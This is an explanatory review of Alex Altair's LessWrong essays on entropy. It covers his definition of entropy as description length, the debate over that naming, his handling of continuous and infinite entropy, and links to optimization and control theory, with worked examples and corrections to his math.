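# Alex Altair's "Entropy from first principles": writing mathematical introductions for AI alignment theorists

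## Why an alignment researcher wrote an introduction to entropy

"Entropy from first principles" is a series of three explanatory essays by Alex Altair, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial intelligence do what people want. Altair published them between October 2022 and March 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, mathematics and the risks of AI. They explain entropy, a quantity that several sciences use and tend to introduce in different ways. Physicists use it to work out how heat spreads and how efficient an engine can be. In information theory, the mathematics of messages and codes, entropy limits how much a file can be compressed without losing data. Altair instead starts from a bare set of possibilities and asks how much information it takes to single one out.

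Altair came to the topic without the usual credentials. Dovetail's *Contributors* page lists him as a former fellow of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the theoretical work on alignment began), a former scholar in the MATS training programme for alignment researchers, and a "two-time college dropout". He now leads Dovetail, a small research group, with the physicist Alfred Harwood. In 2025 Dovetail won a grant from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, and advertised for roughly four to six people to do purely mathematical work. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried another of its recruitment notices in April 2026. Altair had no such group when he wrote the entropy essays. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), he describes working without advisers or teammates since the start of 2022, at a stage he compares to the beginning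 of a PhD.

### From agents to entropy

Altair works in agent foundations. An agent is something with a model of the world and something like a goal, which it acts to bring about. People are agents, and a powerful AI may be one too. Researchers in the field want a mathematical account of what agents are and how they behave. Altair compares the account they hope for to Newton's *Principia*, which described how bodies move, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which says exactly what a step-by-step procedure can compute. He thinks theory is unusually important here because humanity may get only one chance to build a powerful AI safely. The field is young enough that, as Altair writes in *About this wiki*, its researchers would agree on very few statements about it.

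In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Altair says that he spends his days reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove theorems, and that he has never felt he needed an experiment. One commenter replied that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that computation may be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat formal definition. The commenter added that anyone who wants to test a theory of agency can study humans and today's AI models. These are serious objections to a theory of agents, but they have much less force against an essay on entropy, a concept that engineers and physicists have been testing for generations. If they apply, it is to the later step from entropy back to agents.

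Altair came to entropy through optimization, which he studied in order to understand agents. He explained to a commenter on *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) that agents are one type of optimizer, and that he wanted to understand the general type first. By optimization he means any process that moves a system's state up some ordering, where the ordering defines what counts as better. The process doesn't require a mind. His simplest example is an imaginary planet covered in craters, where space probes land all over the surface and roll to the bottoms. His complicated example is a rocket that carries samples from the same planet back to Earth. In both cases the system ends up in a small part of the space of possible outcomes, and a theory of optimization needs entropy to measure how small that part is.

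Three coin tosses can illustrate the terms needed here. They have eight possible results, from HHH to TTT, and each result, such as HTH, is a state. Physicists say "microstate" when they want to stress that the description is complete. A macrostate is a set of microstates with a property in common, such as "two heads", which contains HHT, HTH and THH. A probability distribution divides a total probability of 1 among the states, so with fair coins each state gets 1/8.

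The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log₂, is how many times the number must be halved to reach 1. Halving eight gives four, then two, then one, so log₂ 8 = 3. Each halving is one bit. Someone can find out which of the eight results came up by asking whether the first coin was heads, which rules out four results, and then asking the same about the second and third coins. Those three questions correspond to three bits. The macrostate "two heads" has three members, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58. That isn't a whole number of questions, but it still measures the size of the set, and it falls between the one bit of a two-member set and the two bits of a four-member set.

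Altair's *Introduction to abstract entropy* (2022) explains that something is a bit because the state could have been otherwise. This corrects a picture common among people who know bits from computers, who tend to think of them as little things in memory. If a switch is on in half of all the possible states and off in the other half, it can be said to hold one bit. If it is on in 99% of the states, it holds much less than a bit, since finding it on rules out almost nothing. Some bits have no location. If a box of balls can vary only in how many balls it contains, whether that number is odd or even splits the states in half, so it is a bit, but it isn't stored in any particular ball, and removing any one of them flips it.

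With this much in place, *Draft* can put a number on optimization. Rank the states from worst to best. Take the state that actually occurred, and let p be the probability of getting a state ranked at least as high. The amount of optimization is log₂(1/p). For someone who tosses three fair coins and wants heads, it comes out like this:

| Result | States at least as good | p | Bits of optimization |
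|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |
| One head | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.19 |
| Two heads | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Three heads | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 3 |

The second head adds less than one bit and the third adds two, because four of the eight results have at least two heads. Entropy gives the same figures. "At least two heads" is a macrostate with four members, so it takes two bits to pick out one of them, compared with three bits to pick out one of all eight results. The difference is one bit, as in the table. Altair calls this gap below the maximum entropy "negentropy". This is the basis for his slogan, in a footnote to *Introduction to abstract entropy*, that "optimization is a decrease in entropy", though he adds that it hides "innumerable subtleties".

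One subtlety is that p depends on what the observer knew beforehand. An observer above the clouds would be surprised that the probes gather in a few places, but someone with a map of the craters would have expected it and would conclude that the crater had done little optimizing. Another subtlety is the choice of ordering. When a commenter said that a solar flare would probably count as an optimizer on this definition, Altair more or less agreed, then raised the worse problem that one can look at where a system ended up, declare that outcome the best, and call the system a powerful optimizer. He considers the problem solved and points to another of his drafts for the solution. Counting the states in a set doesn't require ranking them, so he could define entropy before settling the ordering problem.

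### What he found when he looked it up

Altair needed the concept of entropy for his research on optimization, but he found the explanations in textbooks, on Wikipedia and in popular science "so poor" that a better one began to seem like a prerequisite for that research. His main complaint was that each source covered only the use of entropy in its own field. He doesn't name a textbook or quote a bad passage, so readers can't check the complaint against a particular case, but it is easy to believe. His own list of reasons to care about entropy includes file compression, engines, the glow of hot objects, the direction of time and the maximum entropy principle (a rule for choosing probabilities when one knows little). An author teaching any one of these topics has little reason to explain what they have in common.

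Altair also had a more personal reason, which he gave the following year in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He writes that explaining an idea to other people is a "superpowered" way of finding the gaps in one's own understanding. He lists "deconfusing others" among his research methods, alongside proving theorems, and says that if he is good at anything, it is understanding complex concepts and communicating them. He puts his mathematical level at about halfway through the first semester of graduate school.

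In *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Altair warns the reader that he is "not an expert in any of the relevant sub-fields". He says that people who know more mathematics and physics have commented on the text, but that he is "just a rationalist trying to understand the world" (a rationalist, on LessWrong, is someone who works at reasoning well). Yet in the last section he says that the preceding pages contain the definition of entropy, "the very source of its meaningfulness", and that everything else called entropy derives from it, adding in parentheses "if my understanding is correct". That is a large claim for a self-declared amateur, and he has yet to publish most of the posts that would have backed it up in detail.

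### Three essays and a list of promises

*Introduction to abstract entropy* appeared on 20 October 2022. It defines the entropy of a state as the number of bits needed to distinguish it from the other states, and it deals almost entirely with finite sets. *A dynamical systems primer for entropy and optimization*, which followed on 10 December, is a reference for readers new to the idea of systems whose states change by a fixed rule. *Dealing with infinite entropy*, published on 1 March 2023, covers continuous quantities, such as position along a line, where specifying an exact value would take infinitely many bits. LessWrong displays this post second in the sequence and the primer third.

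Altair kept one of the promises in his introduction by writing the essay on infinite entropy, but several others are outstanding. He said he would explain exactly where the second law of thermodynamics comes from (roughly, that the entropy of a closed system tends to increase) and exactly when it holds, which he believes is far more often than the word "thermodynamics" suggests. He also said he would show how several named types of entropy follow from the abstract one. He planned to discuss what "order" means, which he suspects is the same as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. He also planned a longer companion to the essay on infinite entropy, with the derivations that it leaves out.

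These posts do not seem to have appeared. In June 2026, LessWrong's *Entropy* tag page listed no later instalment by Altair, but the page is incomplete and omits even the primer, so an untagged post could exist. The optimization work that the entropy essays were meant to support is also unfinished. Altair posted *Draft* with its "TODO" notes still in it, explaining that he had been working on it "for too long" and that the world was moving too quickly.

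There is no announcement of a book either. The closest thing is Altair's review of his own *Introduction to abstract entropy* for the forum's yearly vote on its best posts. He wrote that he was proud of the craftsmanship and that the piece "would also look great printed in a book", followed by a smiley.

### The reader he had in mind

Altair writes for someone who has picked up a few facts about entropy but cannot make them fit together. He tells this reader to skip ahead if a fact they already know gets in the way, or to read on and trust that the text will reach it. He insists only that they know logarithms. The research agenda comes with a warning that parts of it may make no sense to people outside the rationalist community. The entropy essays hardly mention AI and need no such warning.

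Most of the equations are optional. In a footnote to *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Altair encourages readers who dislike derivations to carry on with the prose. He explains that he included derivations only when the structure of the equations had helped him understand something, not as rigorous proofs. He also writes everything in binary. Other alphabets would work, and other fields use logarithms in other bases, but the results differ only in units, like metres and feet, and using two symbols throughout saves the reader from repeated conversions.

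"Entropy from first principles" uses toys and games as examples. *Guess Who?*, the children's game in which players find a hidden character by asking yes-or-no questions, illustrates halving a set of possibilities. The Rubik's Cube has so many states that specifying a random one takes about 65 bits, and no law determines how it moves from one to the next, since a player can turn any face or none. Readers who associate entropy with heat, decay and the passage of time therefore first encounter it in an object where none of these plays a part.

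Altair puts most of his qualifications in seventeen footnotes. In one, he admits that halving the remaining cards is not quite the best way to win *Guess Who?*, because a player who has fallen behind does better to gamble on a name. In another, he explains that he writes "binary string" instead of "bit string" because a row of 0s and 1s contains bits only if each symbol could have been the other one. Beginners can skip both notes, while experts will find their likely objections already addressed. He had help with this, and he opens the essay by thanking ten people by name, "among others", including the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

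## Entropy as the number of bits that distinguish a state

In *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Altair defines entropy as the number of bits it takes to tell one state apart from the others. The states can be anything, and they need not have energy, temperature, a position in space or assigned probabilities. Their entropy depends on how many there are and how people have agreed to describe them.

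Because of that agreement, Altair calls entropy "subjective" in one sense. He compares descriptions of states to barcodes. A shop can give its shortest barcode to any product, and any state can likewise have low entropy under some labelling scheme. Once people have settled on a scheme, though, the length of each label is a fact that anyone can check, and no scheme can make every label short. The only binary strings of length 1 are 0 and 1, so at most two states can have an entropy of one bit. At most four can have two bits, and at most eight can have three. Low-entropy states are rare because short strings are rare, though Altair thinks people often look for a deeper reason, perhaps something about our universe.

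### Two ways to label 31 states

The cheapest way to label a set of states is to use the shortest strings first, starting with the empty string, which has no symbols at all. A set of 31 states uses up every string of up to four symbols:

| Length of label | Number of labels | Total bits | Bits that the length alone gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.95 |
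| 3 | 8 | 24 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 0.95 |

The 31 labels contain 98 bits in total, an average of about 3.16 each. Altair derives a formula for the average in a set of W states. When W is one less than a power of 2, as 31 is, the average is exactly log(W + 1) − 2 + log(W + 1)/W, with logarithms in base 2. The last term shrinks towards zero as W grows, so the average label in a large set is about two bits shorter than log W. Altair ignores this difference for large sets and uses log W.

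His other scheme is *Guess Who?*, in which each question should rule out half of the remaining cards. With 31 cards this takes about log 31 = 4.95 questions. Since the number of questions must be whole, the best real strategy needs five for thirty of the cards and four for the other one, an average of 4.97. A list of yes/no answers is also a binary string, so the game labels the cards too, but its labels are nearly two bits longer on average than the first scheme's. This is puzzling, because halving the possibilities seems like the best possible strategy.

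Altair explains that the end of a short string carries information. Suppose a player learns a card's label one symbol at a time, and the first symbol is 0. The label might be complete, or it might go on to become 00 or 011. To tell, the player needs a third possible reply besides "yes" and "no", which Altair calls "all done". The last column of the table shows how much information this reply adds. Learning only that a label has four symbols narrows 31 states down to 16, which is 0.95 bits of information. Averaged over all 31 states, the length carries 1.79 bits and the symbols carry 3.16, for a total of 4.95 bits, the same as in *Guess Who?*. Someone who receives each label on a separate card can see where it stops, but someone reading an unbroken stream of symbols can't.

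### When some states are more likely than others

Altair next imagines a friend who picks the "Susan" card half the time. The best opening question is then "Is it Susan?", because it halves the probability, even though it may rule out only one card. Say there are three other cards: Tom, with probability 1/4, and Ann and Bill, with 1/8 each. Asking about Susan, then Tom, then Ann, and writing 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives these labels:

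| Card | Probability | Label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tom | 1/4 | 01 | 2 |
| Ann | 1/8 | 001 | 3 |
| Bill | 1/8 | 000 | 3 |

The average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for a player who ignores the friend's habits. These labels form a prefix code, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another, so a reader knows where each one ends without an "all done" signal. For example, the stream 1001011 can only mean Susan, Ann, Tom, Susan.

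Altair states without proof that no prefix code can do better here. A set of online notes, *algo info theory*, helps to show why with a picture in which each label gives the first digits after the point in a binary fraction. The label 1 then covers every number from 1/2 up to 1, the label 01 covers those from 1/4 to 1/2, and a label of L bits covers 1/2ᴸ of the line between 0 and 1. Since no label begins another, these stretches can't overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. This rule, known as Kraft's inequality, means that a short label for one state leaves less room for the others. The average label length is lowest when each state's stretch is as long as its probability p, which makes its label log(1/p) bits long. The average is then the sum of p × log(1/p) over all the states, which is Shannon entropy. In physics the same formula is called Gibbs entropy.

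Altair doesn't discuss the fact that labels can be longer on average than the Shannon entropy. If one outcome has probability 2/3 and the other 1/3, the entropy is 0.92 bits, but each outcome needs a whole bit because a label can't have a fraction of a symbol. According to *algo info theory*, the best prefix code has an average length between the Shannon entropy and one bit more. Labelling long runs of outcomes together divides that excess of at most one bit across the whole run, so it becomes negligible per outcome.

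Without the prefix rule, the average can be well below the Shannon entropy. If Susan gets the empty string, Tom 0, Ann 1 and Bill 00, the average is 0.625 bits. Again, where each label ends carries some of the information.

### Negentropy

Negentropy is how far a state's entropy falls below the maximum. It measured optimization in the coin-toss example, and it applies to computer files too. Altair gives the example of a 3 KB file that compresses to 1 KB without losing any information. The file's entropy is roughly 1 KB and its negentropy is the other 2 KB, since a maximum-entropy file of the same size would not compress at all. The compression program supplies the labelling scheme, so a better program might compress the same file further, which would give it a lower entropy. Negentropy also depends on how many states are possible. If that number doubles and a state keeps its label, the state's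 entropy stays the same but its negentropy rises by one bit.

Altair counts how many halvings it takes to get from the whole set to a macrostate. When all states are equally likely, this count equals the difference in entropy between the two. When they aren't, he halves the probability instead of the number of states, and the two measures can differ. In the four-card game, "Susan" is one halving away from the whole set, but the entropy falls from 1.75 bits to zero once the player knows that the card is Susan. Altair doesn't mention this conflict. Halvings suit his purposes better because they match the log(1/p) with which he measures optimization.

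### Trying the definition on a Rubik's Cube

A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion states, a number whose base-2 logarithm is about 65.2. Altair gives the solved state the empty string, so its entropy is zero. Twelve states are one quarter turn away, since each of the six faces can turn in two directions. If these are assigned the shortest remaining strings, two of them, chosen arbitrarily, get one bit, four get two bits and six get three. Taken together as a macrostate, the twelve have an entropy of log 12, or 3.58 bits.

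Under any labeling scheme, fewer than one in a thousand of the cube's states can have a label shorter than 55 bits. Altair uses this to explain why people associate low entropy with order. There are few orderly states, so someone who cares about them can give them the short labels. He adds that any reasonable idea of order works, as long as people use it consistently. This is correct but incomplete, because any particular scrambled cube is just as rare as the solved one. Rarity explains why only some states can have short labels, but not which states should have them.

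Altair then suggests that a natural choice is to measure a state's entropy by the number of moves needed to solve it, so one quarter turn might mean one bit. A move can't be exactly one bit, because twelve states are one move away and only two binary strings have length 1. He addresses this in a footnote. Cube enthusiasts write each move as a letter for the face, adding an apostrophe if the turn is anticlockwise, so six of the one-move states have one-symbol labels and six have two-symbol labels. He says such differences amount to a constant factor.

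The reply is partly right, because a list of moves can label a state. Each move is one of twelve, so it takes 3.58 bits in binary, and converting moves to bits at that rate is only a change of units. But lists of moves use more bits than necessary. There are 144 ways to make two quarter turns and only 114 states exactly two moves from solved, partly because turning the left face and then the right has the same effect as turning them in the opposite order. The hardest positions are 26 moves away, so their lists take 93 bits, when 65 would be enough. The number of moves can't serve as the number of bits either, because there are only about 134 million binary strings of up to 26 symbols, far too few to label 43 quintillion states.

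The difference affects one of Altair's own examples. He says that a cube ten moves from solved has large negentropy because the maximum is 26 moves. His conclusion holds, but calculating the negentropy requires counting states rather than moves. If the shortest labels go to the states nearest to solved, a cube ten moves away gets a label of at most 35 bits, while the longest labels have 65, so its negentropy is at least 30 bits.

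### The argument over the name

The most persistent criticism in the comments concerned the word "entropy". Adam Scherlis liked the abstract idea but thought Altair had applied the name to the wrong part of it. In physics and information theory, he argued, "entropy" means what Altair calls "average entropy", an average over a probability distribution. The number for a single state, log(1/p), he said, already has names such as "surprisal" and "self-information".

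Altair replied that an average number of apples is still a number of apples, so an average of entropies can be an entropy. Scherlis answered that the comparison fails because Shannon entropy uses the same probabilities twice, once to calculate each state's number and once to weight those numbers in the average. Altair pointed out that in his account the labels are assigned first and need not depend on any probabilities. They depend on the distribution only when they are chosen to give the lowest possible average. Scherlis accepted that he had missed this.

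Suppose the friend in the four-card game changes habits and always picks Ann, while the labels stay the same. Ann's label still has three bits, so Altair would say that her entropy is three. But the Shannon entropy of the friend's choice is now zero, because the choice is certain. In information theory, Altair's three bits are the cross-entropy, which is the average length of labels designed for one distribution when the states come from another.

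Altair made this choice because he wanted one notion that also covered Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given string), which specialists sometimes call algorithmic entropy. Scherlis hadn't realised this, and he apologised and amended his criticism. He still thought the mismatch with ordinary usage was unjustified, but decided that Altair didn't need a disclaimer as long as he kept using the words "minimum" and "average" where they applied. Altair was open to renaming the single-state quantity, preferably to "description length".

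Nate Soares of MIRI had praised the naming as a bold move that tied the subject together, though he wasn't sure he would have made it himself. After a long argument, he and Scherlis agreed to treat entropy as a function of two distributions, the one the states come from and the one the labels suit. They would use plain "entropy" only when the two are the same. Altair put off a decision, saying that a change would mean rewriting a lot of prose and that he would think harder about it if more than two people were involved. *Dealing with infinite entropy*, which Altair published less than five months after the introduction, still assigns an entropy to a single state.

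Scherlis was right about usage, and the mismatch is most likely to confuse beginners. Someone who learns the subject from Altair and then opens a textbook will find "entropy" used for what Altair calls "average entropy", and no entropy defined for a single state. Altair's case depends on whether the broader notion is useful enough to outweigh this confusion.

### Programs as labels

The Rubik's Cube example left open which states should get the short labels. Kolmogorov complexity settles this by labelling each state with the shortest program that makes a chosen computer print a description of it. A million zeros have a short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list of results. The choice of computer or programming language changes a label's length by at most a constant, because a program written for one can run on another with a translator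 attached. Altair notes that a scheme that gives crystals short labels would not give one to particles that spell out the digits of π. Kolmogorov complexity gives both short labels, since short programs can produce both. However, no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and compressing a file gives only an upper limit.

Two months after the argument in the comments, Soares proposed a correction in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*. He objected that Kolmogorov complexity counts only the shortest program, although having many programs also makes an output simple. For example, a program that draws a room can put the origin of its coordinates in any corner. Soares gives each program of L bits a weight of 1/2ᴸ, adds up the weights of all the programs with the same output, and takes the logarithm of 1 over the total. Two programs of 17 bits then count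 as much as one of 16. The result is a cross-entropy, with the outputs of random programs as one distribution and the single actual output as the other. Readers pointed out that for finite strings it differs from Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which specialists already knew. Soares conceded this and withdrew much of his complaint about the field's theorems, though he still thinks his version suits the laws of physics better.

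That constant helps Altair because it means that Kolmogorov complexity and the entropy of probability distributions belong to one mathematical family. In *Algorithmic Thermodynamics*, the mathematician John Baez (2023) makes the stronger claim that Kolmogorov complexity is a special case of entropy, up to a bounded error. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, keep the two further apart, presenting them as theories that share a purpose up to a point but differ fundamentally.

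The most direct support for Altair came from physics. In *Thermodynamic entropy = Kolmogorov complexity*, Ebtekar (2024) told a specialist mailing list about a forthcoming paper with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. The paper argues that Kolmogorov complexity is the most principled basis for thermodynamic entropy. In February 2025, Ebtekar published a LessWrong post with the same title for alignment researchers who borrow ideas from physics, and linked to Altair's introduction.

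*Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) builds on a definition by the computer scientist Péter Gács, who divides the possible states of a physical system into small cells. He defines the entropy of a state as, roughly, the number of bits that a fixed computer needs to identify its cell. This is very close to Altair's definition, with the computer as the agreed scheme. Ebtekar and Hutter stress in the 2025 version that nobody has to choose macrostates or probabilities beforehand, so the definition applies even to systems far from equilibrium. The entropy of an individual state determines how much work someone can extract from it, while the Gibbs–Shannon formula gives only the average for a known distribution. Ebtekar and Hutter also prove a version of the second law, in which entropy seldom decreases if the chance of moving to each cell depends only on the present cell.

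So Altair was right that a single state can have an entropy, and that physicists may have good reason to want one. But Ebtekar and Hutter's results depend on labels that a computer fixes, so the results don't carry over to just any scheme that people agree on, such as counting the moves to a solved cube. Ebtekar and Hutter also keep the adjective "algorithmic", as does *A Physical Framework for Algorithmic Entropy* (2026), which tries to teach the same connection. If Altair had used an adjective too, he would have avoided most of Scherlis's objection.

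An older proposal combines both kinds of entropy. The physicist Wojciech Zurek suggested, in an abstract that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces, that physical entropy is the information an observer lacks, which Shannon's formula measures, plus the length of the shortest description of what the observer already knows. Before looking at a randomly scrambled Rubik's Cube, a person lacks 65.2 bits and has almost nothing to describe. After looking, the person lacks no information but almost certainly needs about 65 bits to write down the result, so the total hardly changes. It drops only if the cube has a short description, as a solved one does.

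## Entropy for continuous states and for systems that change

Altair's introduction deals with finite sets of states, but many quantities vary continuously. Suppose a friend picks a number between 0 and 1, and a player asks which half of the range it lies in, then which half of that half, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval about a thousandth wide. That interval and every later one still contain infinitely many numbers, so the questions never end and the number's label is infinitely long. A cleverer labelling scheme wouldn't help, because there are more points on a line than finite binary strings. Someone could number all the strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is impossible for the points.

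In *Dealing with infinite entropy*, Altair tries two ways to avoid infinite entropy. One is to stop asking questions once the answer is precise enough. The other is to start with finitely many points and see what happens to the equations as their number grows.

### Differential entropy

A dart has zero probability of hitting any exact point on a board, although it always lands somewhere. Mathematicians handle this with a probability density p(x). The area under its curve over any interval is the probability of landing in that interval. The total area is 1, so a uniform distribution over a length of 4 has density 1/4, and one over a length of 1/2 has density 2.

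To label a point x, Altair finds the value that splits the total probability in half, writes 0 if x is to the left of it and 1 if x is to the right, then repeats this within the half that contains x. Getting close to x takes fewer halvings where the density is high than where it is low.

To compare points fairly, he needs a measure that depends only on the density at x, and not on bumps in the curve nearby. So he replaces the curve with a flat one of the same height. If p(1.48) = 0.25, then 1.48 is as unlikely as any point in a uniform distribution over a length of 4, and two halvings reduce that length to 1. The general formula is h(x) = log 1/p(x), again with logarithms in base 2:

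| Length of uniform distribution | Density | h, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | −1 |

The last value is negative because the interval is shorter than 1 and would have to double to reach that length. So h can't be the length of a label. Altair calls h the differential entropy of x, though textbooks normally use the term for the average of h over the whole distribution.

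A player needs h(x) + log(1/ε) bits to find x to within an interval of width ε. For a width of 1/8, this is 2 + 3 = 5 bits when the distribution has length 4, and −1 + 3 = 2 bits when it has length 1/2. Altair writes the target as "a ± ε", but that interval is 2ε wide, as the commenter Martín Soto pointed out, so Altair's answer is off by one bit.

### Do the infinities cancel?

For his second approach, Altair places n points along the line and gives each a share of the probability around it. As n grows, the entropy H of a point takes the form

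H = h + M + log n.

Here h is the differential entropy, M is a finite number that depends on how the points are arranged, and only log n goes to infinity. Altair omits the derivation, but its main step is short. Let m(x) be the fraction of the points that lie in each unit of length near x. Then there are n × m(x) points per unit of length there, so each has probability p(x) / (n × m(x)). The logarithm of 1 over this probability is log(1/p(x)) + log m(x) + log n, so M is log m(x).

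Altair concludes that two infinite entropies can have a finite difference. He adds that if someone takes the limit "in the same way" for both distributions, the Ms cancel too, leaving only the difference in h. Uniform distributions over lengths of 4 and 2 provide a test, since their values of h are 2 and 1:

| Arrangement | Entropy for length 4 | Entropy for length 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
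| Same spacing (1,024 and 512 points) | 10 bits | 9 bits | 1 bit |
| Same number (1,024 points each) | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |

The infinities cancel in both cases because the differences stay the same however many points there are. But the two cases give different answers, and either arrangement could reasonably count as "the same way". With the same spacing, both distributions share the same set of 1,024 points, and the shorter distribution leaves half of them unused. M is then −2 for both, so it cancels. With the same number of points, M is −2 for the longer distribution and −1 for the shorter, which cancels the difference in h. Altair's full formula gives the right answer each time, but his shortcut of dropping the Ms works only when both distributions share the same set of points.

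Altair mentions a harder case in a footnote, where the points could all have probability 1/n and crowd together where the density is high. Then m equals p, M equals −h, and every point in every distribution has an entropy of log n. This contradicts his statement that M doesn't depend on p. He also leaves the reader an exercise about a "subtlety" in average entropies. The answer is probably that M can vary along the line, so its average can differ between two distributions even when they share the same points.

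Altair ends with an analogy about people who live at the tops of skyscrapers and have never seen the ground. For all they know, the buildings are infinitely tall. They can still see which roofs are higher, count the storeys between them, and agree to call one level zero. Each storey corresponds to a bit. This works because the residents can compare heights by looking straight across between buildings, which corresponds to using a shared ruler in the mathematics.

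A commenter, Dagon, asked why anyone should think the number of states is infinite rather than very large. Richard Kennaway answered that continuous methods don't depend on the number being infinite. Engineers treat water as continuous although it consists of atoms, and the method works as long as the atoms are much smaller than anything they measure.

### Metres and centimetres

The standard objection to differential entropy is that it depends on units. A uniform distribution over 4 metres has an h of 2 bits. Measured in centimetres, the length is 400 and h is log 400, or 8.64 bits. The change of units adds log 100 = 6.64 bits, although the object is the same. Differences in h between points don't change, because every h rises by the same amount.

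Other changes of description cause a bigger problem, because they change h by different amounts for different states. Suppose the side of a square is equally likely to have any length up to 2 metres. Every side length then has an h of 1 bit. If we describe the same squares by area, a square with a side of half a metre still has an h of 1 bit, but one with a side of 2 metres has 3 bits, because the probability density is lower at larger areas.

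To remedy this, the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed measuring the density against a reference distribution. He replaces log 1/p(x) with log m(x)/p(x), where m is the reference density. Changing units, or switching from side length to area, multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. For example, if the reference is uniform over 8 metres, a uniform distribution over 4 of those metres has an entropy of −1 bit, whether lengths are measured in metres or centimetres. Its negentropy is 1 bit, because it covers half the reference's range. Jaynes's proposal came up when Scherlis and Soares argued over the word "entropy".

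Altair's formula also gives this result once M is understood as log m(x), since h + M is then exactly Jaynes's quantity, with the arrangement of points as the reference. Altair's essay therefore contained the answer to the objection, but he presented M as left over from the limit and recommended h for being "conveniently not a function of anything other than the value of p at x".

Someone still has to choose the reference. In the physics of particles, the usual choice gives equal weight to equal ranges of position and momentum, and other choices can lead to false predictions about heat. Quantum mechanics supports this choice and sets a natural size for the cells, related to Planck's constant, so physicists can go back to counting states. Classical mechanics offers a separate reason for the choice, based on how states change.

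### Rules that merge states

Altair's primer on dynamical systems defines a dynamical system as a set of states with an evolution rule, a function that takes each state to the next one. Time can advance in steps or continuously. A trajectory is the sequence of states that follows from a starting state. Trajectories never end, because every state must have a successor. A system at rest is in a state that is its own successor.

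When several numbers describe a state, each can serve as a dimension of a space called phase space. Five particles in a box each need three numbers for position and three for velocity, so their phase space has 30 dimensions. A single point in it describes all five particles. For a Rubik's Cube, "always turn the front face clockwise" is an evolution rule that returns the cube to its starting position every four steps.

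The definition allows two states to have the same successor. The primer mentions this only in passing, but whether entropy can fall depends on it. In an example that is not Altair's, a system has eight equally likely states, numbered 0 to 7. One rule adds 1 and sends 7 back to 0. Another halves the number and rounds down, so 6 and 7 both become 3.

| Steps | Possible states when adding 1 | Entropy | Possible states when halving | Entropy |
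|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 bits | 8 | 3 bits |
| 1 | 8 | 3 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| 2 | 8 | 3 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 8 | 3 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

A rule that never merges states can't send eight states into four, because at least two would have to share a successor. The halving rule sends all eight to 0, which lowers the entropy by 3 bits.

A state can still change to one with a shorter label without merging. Under the adding rule, 7 becomes 0, which might have the shortest label. But since low-entropy states are rare and the rule never merges states, only a few high-entropy states can lead to them. This is close to the second law of thermodynamics, the subject of one of Altair's unwritten posts.

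Under classical mechanics, different states of an isolated system never become the same state. By Liouville's theorem, a set of states in phase space may change shape as it moves, but its volume stays the same. This is the classical reason for giving equal ranges of position and momentum equal weight. The theorem also keeps entropy constant, which seems to conflict with the second law, under which entropy tends to rise. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, explain that entropy usually rises when someone divides phase space into cells and tracks only the cells.

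Arnold's cat map, one of the primer's examples, illustrates this. It shears an image and rearranges its pixels at every step without ever merging two of them. Pixels that start in one corner soon scatter over the whole image. An observer who knows only which regions they have reached must allow for every pixel in those regions, so the number of possibilities goes up even though the exact set of pixels has not grown. After 150 steps, the primer's image returns to its original form. A gas would take far longer than the age of the universe to return to its starting state.

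Optimization can be a decrease in entropy only for part of the world. When Altair's space probes roll to the bottom of a crater, many landing sites lead to one resting place, so different states seem to merge. The full physical states remain distinct, because probes that landed in different places leave different vibrations in the ground. The entropy of the probes' positions falls, and the entropy of their surroundings rises by at least as much.

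LessWrong's *Optimization* page gives optimization a narrower meaning, which involves searching for actions that are predicted to hit an improbable target. The page contrasts the chess program Stockfish, whose victory is easier to predict than its next move, with a ball rolling down a mountain, whose path can be predicted by following the slope. Altair's definition covers both, but entropy can also help to distinguish them because it limits what a system can achieve without making observations.

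### What a controller gains by looking

A fixed list of turns solves a Rubik's Cube from only one starting position. Two different starting positions never lead to the same final position, so a randomly scrambled cube remains just as random after the turns. People who solve cubes look at them first so they can choose turns that suit the starting position.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove a limit on how much observing a system can help a controller. An explanation of their theorem appeared on LessWrong on 15 December 2025, followed by a sequel, *Proof Explained*. The profiles of Altair and Harwood, who lead Dovetail, both list the two posts, so the work is theirs. Harwood was well placed to write about controllers because his PhD, according to Dovetail, dealt with feedback loops in quantum mechanics.

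The posts compare "blind" controllers, whose actions don't depend on the state of the system, with "sighted" ones, whose actions do. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop controllers. The theorem also uses mutual information, which here means the average number of bits that someone learns about the starting state by finding out which action the controller took. It is zero for a blind controller. The theorem is:

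fall in entropy ≤ largest fall possible for a blind controller + mutual information.

So each bit of information can buy at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

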